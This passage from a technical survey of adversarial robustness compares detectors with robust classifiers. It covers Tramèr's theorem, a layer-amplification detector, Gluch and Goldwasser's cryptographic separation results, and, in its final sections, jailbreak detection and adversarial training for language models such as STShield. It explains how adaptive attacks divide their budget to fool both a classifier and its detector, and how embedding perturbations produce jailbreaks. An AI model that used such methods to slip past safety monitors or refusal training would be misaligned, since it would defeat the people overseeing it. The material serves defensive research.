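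This also allows a check with Tramèr's theorem. Against AutoAttack, the most robust system has a robust accuracy with detection between 74% and 84%, depending on how much the refused clean images overlap with the successful attacks. The theorem would then imply a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255. The best classifier in the audit had 79% at 4/255, so the AutoAttack result is believable. A score of 94.5% could not be robust accuracy with detection for any of the four classifiers, because none classifies more than 92.2% of clean images correctly.

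### Inconsistencies between layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look for traces of an attack inside the classifier itself. A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's features into new ones. Let d_k be the average squared change that a perturbation causes in the features of layer k. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the amplification from one layer to the next is:

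A_k = d_(k+1) / d_k

If a perturbation changes one layer's features by 0.01 on this measure and the next layer's by 0.5, the amplification is 50. Yun and colleagues compared attacks with harmless alterations such as cropping, flipping and random noise, using four network designs on three datasets. At least one amplification exceeded the normal range for harmless alterations in 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, a single step between layers accounted for 70% of the total amplification in an attacked image.

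These measurements require the clean original, which a system in use does not have. The detector therefore relies on two indirect scores:

- The recovery score uses small networks that have learned, from clean images only, to reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer. An attack can leave the early features almost intact while the last layer's features point to a wrong class, and some of the reconstructions then fail. The score is high if the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers.
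- The output score applies a few learned transformations to the image, chosen so that clean images keep their class. It is high if the network's answer changes a lot although its internal features change little.

The detector measures how many standard deviations each score is from its typical value on clean images, then adds the squares of these two numbers. If the two scores were independent, a threshold of about 6 would flag 5% of clean images. An image 2.5 standard deviations from the typical value on either score would exceed this threshold, since 2.5² is 6.25.

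At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 99.3% of the PGD images and 88.9% of the AutoAttack images that had fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255. An older detector called LID, which examines how densely clean images surround the input in the network's feature space, did much worse in the same comparison. Even after training on PGD images, LID had an AUC of 0.68 on them, while the two new scores had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.99 when used separately. Beadini and Masi cite a far better result for LID, a detection rate of 94% on PGD images with a somewhat larger budget, so its results vary widely even on ordinary classifiers. Neither comparison tested LID on adversarially trained classifiers.

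Adversarial training works against the amplification that Yun and colleagues rely on. A network that gives the same answer for every small change to an image need not amplify those changes as much on the way to its output. An attack that still succeeds must change the answer, so some amplification has to remain, but it could be smaller or spread over more layers. Yun and colleagues did not compare amplification in ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network.

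### Three adversarially trained classifiers

They did test the finished detector on three adversarially trained classifiers under an adaptive attack. System robust accuracy rose from 6.84% to 77.44%, from 12.71% to 74.57%, and from 55.88% to 83.08%. They also report the true-positive rate over all attacked images. Flagging an image raises system robust accuracy only if the classifier got that image wrong, so we can work out from these figures which images the detector flagged.

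| Classifier's robust accuracy | All attacked images flagged | Flagged among those that fooled the classifier | Flagged among those it got right | System robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 72% | 76% | 22% | 77% |
| 12.7% | 64% | 71% | 15% | 75% |
| 55.9% | 73% | 62% | 82% | 83% |

On the most robust classifier, for example, the detector flagged 73.03% of attacked images but added only 27.20 points to the score. The other 45.83 points came from flags on images the classifier had already classified correctly, which made up 82% of its correct answers under attack.

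This detector therefore still works on a fairly robust classifier, but it flags correct answers more often than wrong ones. Flagging 73% of attacked images at random would have brought the system to 88.1%, five points higher than this detector did. The same number of flags could have covered every wrong answer, since the classifier was wrong on only 44% of images.

This result occurs partly because the detector is designed to find signs that someone has altered the image, and a failed attack alters it too. Pang and colleagues' rejector is instead designed to identify wrong answers.

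The detector caught 76% of successful attacks on the least robust classifier, 71% on the next and 62% on the most robust. Three classifiers are too few to establish a trend, and two of them are barely robust, so only one resembles the adversarially trained classifiers that developers would use. Yun and colleagues do not name the three or say how they differ in design and training. They also do not state the false-positive rate for this test, which strongly affects the results. On an ordinary classifier, raising that rate from 5% to 15% increased the system's robust accuracy under adaptive attack by 11 to 17 points. Using a different threshold for each classifier could produce the whole apparent decline.

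### One budget for two goals

In a separate adaptive test, Yun and colleagues did vary the false-positive rate. They used PGD at 8/255 to fool the classifier and lower the detector's score at the same time, and tried three weights on lowering the score. The table shows the range of system robust accuracy across the three weights, counting only images the classifier got right before the attack.

| False-positive rate | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier |
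|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.7–23.4% | 93.3–93.6% |
| 25% | 44.5–54.3% | 94.0–95.4% |
| 50% | 68.5–74.8% | 96.3–97.3% |

Their other measurements suggest that the combination is so much harder to attack because an attacker has to divide the budget between fooling the classifier and lowering the recovery score. On images from successful PGD attacks, the direction of change that best fools the classifier conflicted in 99.8% of cases with the one that best lowers the recovery score.

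An attacker can easily make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer. In one set of tests, an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 was enough to reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 6%, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. This leaves most of the larger budget for evading the detector. An adversarially trained classifier may force the attacker to use nearly all of it on getting a wrong answer. This is the best argument that anomaly detectors and adversarial training help each other, and it holds even if the traces of an attack become fainter.

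Yun and colleagues do not report the adversarially trained classifier's robust accuracy without the detector, so the experiment does not show how much the detector contributes. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% added only three or four points with this classifier. That would be expected if most of the 93% came from images on which the attack never fooled the classifier.

The attack may also have been too weak. At every threshold, against both classifiers, it did best with the largest of the three weights on evading the detector, so a larger weight might have done better. It ran for 50 steps from a random starting point, and Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks on the detector and more restarts remain to be tried. To check that misleading gradients had not protected the system, they also ran an attack that uses no gradients, and the system with an ordinary classifier scored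 97.6%. But that attack did not try to evade the detector, so the detector's own gradients may still be misleading.

### What a detector can take away

Some defences try to clean the image, or adjust the network, before classification. Francesco Croce and colleagues tested several of these in 2022 with stronger attacks, and found that some made an adversarially trained classifier less robust than it was alone. The added component gives the attacker something new to exploit, and can itself turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

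A detector that leaves the classifier's answers unchanged cannot do that, but it can replace right answers with refusals, a loss that robust accuracy with detection does not measure. The most robust of Yun and colleagues' three classifiers gave the right answer on 55.9% of attacked images. Adding the detector reduced right answers to 10% and wrong answers from 44% to 17%, and the system refused the other 73%. That is worthwhile only where a wrong answer is much worse than a refusal.

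Anomaly detectors can also reject clean images that are merely unusual. Yun and colleagues set the threshold of a detector on an ordinary classifier to flag 5% of standard CIFAR-10 images, and it then flagged 79% of heavily pixelated images and 35% of images with strong random noise. Setting a new threshold on images of the same kind brought both rates back to about 5%, but this works only if the developer knows in advance what kind of images the system will receive.

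## Whether the link holds under limited computing power and for generative models

Tramèr's theorem links detection to robust classification, but it needs a search that no computer could finish, and it covers only small changes to inputs that have one correct class. It leaves open whether a similar link holds when everyone has limited computing power, and whether the link extends to generative models, which can often answer the same prompt correctly in many ways. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) uses methods from cryptography to prove that a link holds for classification but fails for at least one generative task.

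### Defence as a protocol

Gluch and Goldwasser treat defence as an exchange of messages between a defender and an attacker:

1. The defender trains a model f and sends it to the attacker. The defender may keep some information private, such as part of the training data.
2. The attacker studies f and sends back an input x̂.
3. The defender responds to x̂.

Both sides can draw a limited number of labelled examples from the same source. Both must also work in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. There is no perturbation budget, so x̂ can be any input.

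In defence by detection, the defender only decides whether to flag x̂. If it does not, f(x̂) stands as the answer. In defence by mitigation, the defender works out an answer of its own, ŷ, and may also flag x̂. Both kinds of defence must meet three conditions:

- Correctness: f is rarely wrong on ordinary inputs.
- Completeness: the defender rarely flags ordinary inputs.
- Soundness: no attacker within the limits can often get a wrong answer past the defender unflagged.

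For a single input and a small failure probability p, soundness means:

detection: Pr[ f(x̂) is valid, or the defender flags x̂ ] ≥ 1 − p

mitigation: Pr[ ŷ is valid, or the defender flags x̂ ] ≥ 1 − p

The attacker may know how the defence works but does not see the defender's private information. This attacker is weaker than the one in most of the adaptive tests described earlier, which had the detector's weights. If it has enough examples, it can still train a stand-in for the hidden part, as Carlini and Wagner did.

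Mitigation is much broader than adversarial training, which takes place entirely in step 1. In step 3, a mitigating defender can collect new data, run a second model that it has kept private, or take a majority vote over slightly altered copies of the input (randomised smoothing). A proof that mitigation can succeed where detection fails therefore doesn't show that adversarial training can.

### The equivalence for classification

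For classification, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that a defence by detection exists exactly when a defence by mitigation does. Turning a detector into a mitigating defence is easy. The defender returns f(x̂) as its answer and copies the detector's flag, which makes the two soundness conditions the same.

In the other direction, the new detector runs the mitigating defence and flags x̂ if that defence flags it or if its output ŷ differs from f(x̂). Suppose f labels an attacked photograph of a cat "dog". A sound mitigating defence will almost always either flag the photograph or output "cat", and the new detector flags it either way. This works because a classification task has only one correct answer, so if two answers differ, at least one is wrong.

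The new detector raises somewhat more false alarms than the mitigating defence. Suppose f is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, and the mitigating defence flags 1% and answers another 1% wrongly without flagging them. The new detector can then flag up to 3% of ordinary inputs. It needs no more fresh examples than the mitigating defence, and its only extra computation is one run of f and a comparison.

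Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier uses a softer version of this rule. The proof shows why such a design can work, and that its guarantee is limited by the robust model it relies on. If the verifier makes the same mistake as the ordinary classifier, the attack goes undetected.

### How this differs from Tramèr's theorem

| | Tramèr | Gluch and Goldwasser |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the attacker may submit | Clean inputs changed within a budget | Any input |
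| Computing power | Unlimited | Polynomial time |
| What a detector is equivalent to | A classifier that answers every input | A defence that may also refuse inputs |
| What the conversion loses | A factor of two in the budget | Slightly higher error and false-alarm rates |

The third row shows why Gluch and Goldwasser need no search. A detector that refuses every attacked image already counts as a mitigating defence, even though it never classifies one correctly. Tramèr's classifier must search because it has to classify these images. The new equivalence therefore does not show that an efficient detector yields an efficient classifier that never refuses an image.

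The opposite conversion, from a robust classifier to a detector, is more useful in practice. A robust classifier and an ordinary one can be combined into a detector that needs no search. But when there is a perturbation budget, this detector is guaranteed only at the budget where the classifier is robust, whereas Tramèr's slower construction is guaranteed at twice that budget.

### A generative task that separates the two

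A detector can be turned into a mitigating defence for generative tasks too. A footnote in the paper says that a mitigating defence can be turned into a detector for these tasks, but the main theorem rules that out. The reverse conversion fails because two good answers to the same prompt usually differ. Two models can write different but accurate summaries of an article, so a detector that relied on disagreement would flag almost everything.

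This only shows that one construction fails. To show that no detector can work, Gluch and Goldwasser built a task from three cryptographic tools, and their theorem assumes that secure versions of all three exist:

- Strongly unforgeable signatures: without the signing key, nobody can produce a new valid signature, even on a message that already has many.
- Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs: short proofs that anyone can check. They show that the prover knows something without revealing it.
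- Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption: a form of encryption that lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, with a user's identity serving as the public key.

Each question in the task has a level k and contains a proof that someone knows k different signatures. A valid answer is a proof for at least k + √k signatures, with the root rounded down, and can itself be used as a new question. Each unencrypted training example reveals one usable signature, so proofs for higher levels take more data. Half of ordinary questions are at level 1, a quarter are at level 2, and so on, so fewer than one in a million is above level 20. A model therefore needs little data to answer almost all of them correctly.

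Suppose the defender has collected 100 signatures and publishes a model that can prove knowledge of up to 100. The attacker asks a level 1 question and keeps feeding the model's answers back as new questions. If the model always gives the smallest valid answer, the levels run 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13 and so on, reaching 97 after 21 answers. The next answer would need 106 signatures, which the model does not have, so the attacker has found a question the model gets wrong.

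A detector could easily flag a level 97 question if it could see the level. But half of ordinary questions are encrypted, so the attacker encrypts this one too. The detector then cannot tell it from an encrypted question at level 1. The detector can compute whether the model's answer is valid, but only in encrypted form, so it cannot read the result.

A mitigating defender does not need to read the questions, so it can answer them even when they are encrypted. It keeps the 100 signatures private and draws enough fresh examples to get 20 more, so it can produce a proof for up to 120 signatures. The published proofs do not reveal the signatures behind them, so the attacker cannot add those signatures to its own to reach a higher level. The hardest question the attacker can send is therefore at about level 100, which needs an answer at level 110. The defender can do this, so it answers correctly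 without ever flagging a question.

In general, if training uses K examples, the mitigating defence needs on the order of √K more examples, and it withstands attackers who have up to a fixed fraction of K. No defence by detection works, even if the detector can draw any polynomial number of examples and the attacker can draw only a constant number.

### How far the separation reaches

The task is highly artificial, since no ordinary dataset consists of encrypted proofs about signatures. The paper has no experiments. The theorem shows that no general method can turn every mitigating defence for a generative task into a detector, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold. It does not show that mitigation is possible without detection for chatbots or image generators.

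The encryption matters because it stops the defender from checking answers. Detection is easy when the defender can check answers efficiently, because it can run f and flag the input if the answer is invalid. A system that writes computer programs can partly do this by running tests. The separation is more relevant to tasks where a wrong answer is hard to recognise.

The defence also depends on what the defender keeps from the attacker. Gluch and Goldwasser acknowledge that the defender could draw the extra examples during training and store them privately, and would then need no new data in step 3. They argue that counting these examples separately is closer to real use, because f was not trained on them and the attacker has not seen them.

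The protocol also ends after one response. An attacker who could send the mitigating defender's answers back as new questions would go from level 100 to 110 and then to 120. Answering the third question would take 130 signatures, but the defender has only 120. The defender could keep up if it collected 20 new signatures for every question and kept them all. A public chatbot answers repeated questions from the same person, so a one-round guarantee would protect it only partly.

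We can learn even less about adversarial training from the theorem. On this task, every published model trained on K examples fails, whatever the training method, including adversarial training. The successful defence works because it has something the published model lacks.

### The 2026 version: computing after the input arrives

In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss released a heavily revised version of the paper under the title *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* It replaces the earlier two kinds of defence with an adversarial defence, which fixes its model and flagging rule before the attacker acts, and an active adversarial defence, which may compute its answers after it receives the input.

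The soundness requirement is weaker than before. For each attacker, the defence must either answer most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flag them at a different rate from ordinary inputs. The defence does not have to recognise individual attacks, and the definition does not limit how many ordinary inputs the defence flags.

The main result for classification is now that every task that is easy enough to learn has either a transferable attack or a defence. The transferable attack uses circuits, or fixed networks of elementary operations, of size S and fools all defenders limited to circuits of size about √S. The defence uses circuits of size about S and withstands all attackers limited to size about √S.

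The proof models attack and defence as a zero-sum game, and its outcome depends on which side wins when both play well. If the defender wins, half of its flagging rule is the 2025 comparison, which flags an input when a second model disagrees with the published one. The earlier equivalence is no longer the main classification result, but the idea behind it is still used.

The guaranteed defence can be very weak. If the error parameter is 1%, the theorem promises one of two things:

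- an attack on which every smaller defender is wrong at least 10% of the time, and which changes its flagging rate by less than one percentage point; or
- a defence that, against each smaller attacker, either is wrong less than 25% of the time or flags the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs from normal by at least 0.005 percentage points.

A difference of 0.005 points is far too small to use for deciding whether to refuse a particular image, so this result does not imply a usable detector.

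The 2025 separation for generative models still holds for the same signature task under new definitions. An active defence that trains on K examples and draws about √K more withstands attackers with up to K/4 examples. Every fixed defence with K examples fails against an attack that uses slightly more than √K examples and makes the defence's model wrong on about a quarter or more of the submitted inputs. The 2025 attack needed only a constant number of examples.

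A new task uses computing time in place of signatures. Each question gives the state of a long computation after ℓ steps, with a short proof that the state is correct. A valid answer is a state at least √ℓ steps later, also with a proof. The theorem assumes that some computations cannot be greatly sped up by running parts of them in parallel, that the proof can be extended at each step, and that the same type of encryption as before exists.

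Leaving aside overheads, suppose training can run the computation for a million steps. The published model can store some of the states reached along the way and use them as answers. An attacker who feeds the model's answers back as questions reaches the last stored answer after about 2,000 answers, then submits an encrypted question that the model cannot answer. An active defence can start from the state inside that question and run another 1,000 steps under encryption, without knowing how far the computation has gone.

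This defence has no secrets and draws no new examples, so its advantage comes entirely from computation on the input it receives. Under the theorem, a defence that computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed published model limited to less than about √S computation per input. The active defence is itself a fixed program that the defender could publish, and it is excluded from the published models only because it uses more computation than that. So on this task the amount of computation per answer matters, not whether the program was fixed in advance.

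The same task shows that more computing power for the attacker does not always produce a transferable attack. Every published model within these limits can be beaten, but no attack of size S fools all defenders of size slightly above √S, because those defenders include the active defence. It is still unknown whether the choice between attack and defence that holds for classification also holds for generative tasks when one side has a larger advantage.

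Evidence from real systems is mixed. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a 2025 study by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues, who found that language models trained to reason step by step resisted many attacks better when they had more computing time per answer, though there were exceptions, including attacks that made the models reason less. Tavish McDonald and colleagues found in 2026 that extra computing time helps mainly when training has already made the model robust to the kind of input it receives. That suggests adversarial training and extra computing time work together. The active defences in the theorems do not use the published model, so the theorems do not explain this effect.

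### Language models trained on embedding perturbations

The nearest equivalent of an adversarial example for a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a safety-trained language model comply with a harmful request. Jailbreaks do not fit the separation neatly because, although the wording of a reply is generative, the decision whether to refuse is closer to classification. Two well-behaved models should both refuse a clearly harmful request, so disagreement between them would again be a sign of error.

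Adversarial training on jailbreaks is slow because a prompt is made of separate words or word fragments, which an attack has to swap one at a time. Developers can instead perturb the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent those words and fragments inside the model. Embeddings can be changed smoothly, so PGD works on them much as it does on images. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why this also protects against attacks that use real prompts. It derives a bound on the harm such attacks can do, and the bound falls as the radius of the perturbations used in training grows.

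A related method also perturbs the model's later layers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version with this objective:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖₂ < 6 of [ L(harmless reply) − L(harmful reply) ]

Here L measures how unlikely a reply is under the model when δ is added to its internal values. The attack uses 16 steps of PGD to find perturbations to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24 that make the harmless reply less likely and the harmful one more likely. Training then adjusts the model to do the reverse. This is the objective of Mądry and colleagues with a different loss and the perturbation moved inside the network.

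The natural next experiment would be to test the same jailbreak detector on a language model before and after adversarial training. No such experiment seems to have been published, though the literature is large and one may exist.

The closest work is *STShield* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trains a language model to detect its own jailbreaks. The model adds a word after each reply, "safe" or "harm", and the system replaces the reply with a refusal if the word is "harm". Training uses 1,000 ordinary prompts and 100 harmful instructions. For each harmful instruction, PGD perturbs the embeddings to make the model both comply and add "safe". The correct final word is "harm" if the model complies and "safe" if it refuses.

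The method sets no explicit norm budget, but PGD takes eight steps of 0.001, so no embedding value moves more than 0.008 from where the search starts. The attacks are newly generated and target both the detector and the model, as in RADAR. But training keeps the model's own reply as the target even when that reply is harmful, so it teaches the model to report a jailbreak, not to resist one.

Wang and colleagues report that the method defends against various jailbreaks and preserves performance on ordinary requests. They compare it with a language model adversarially trained on embedding perturbations, but they do not add a detector to that model, so the test cannot show whether adversarial training and detection work better together.

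The training labels are also crude, because a reply counts as a successful jailbreak if it contains no standard refusal phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". One of the two measures of attack success uses the same rule. A harmless but evasive reply would count as a jailbreak, so the detector may partly be learning to recognise replies without a refusal. That would be a particular problem on an adversarially trained model, where more attacks fail and the detector has to distinguish failed attacks from successful ones.
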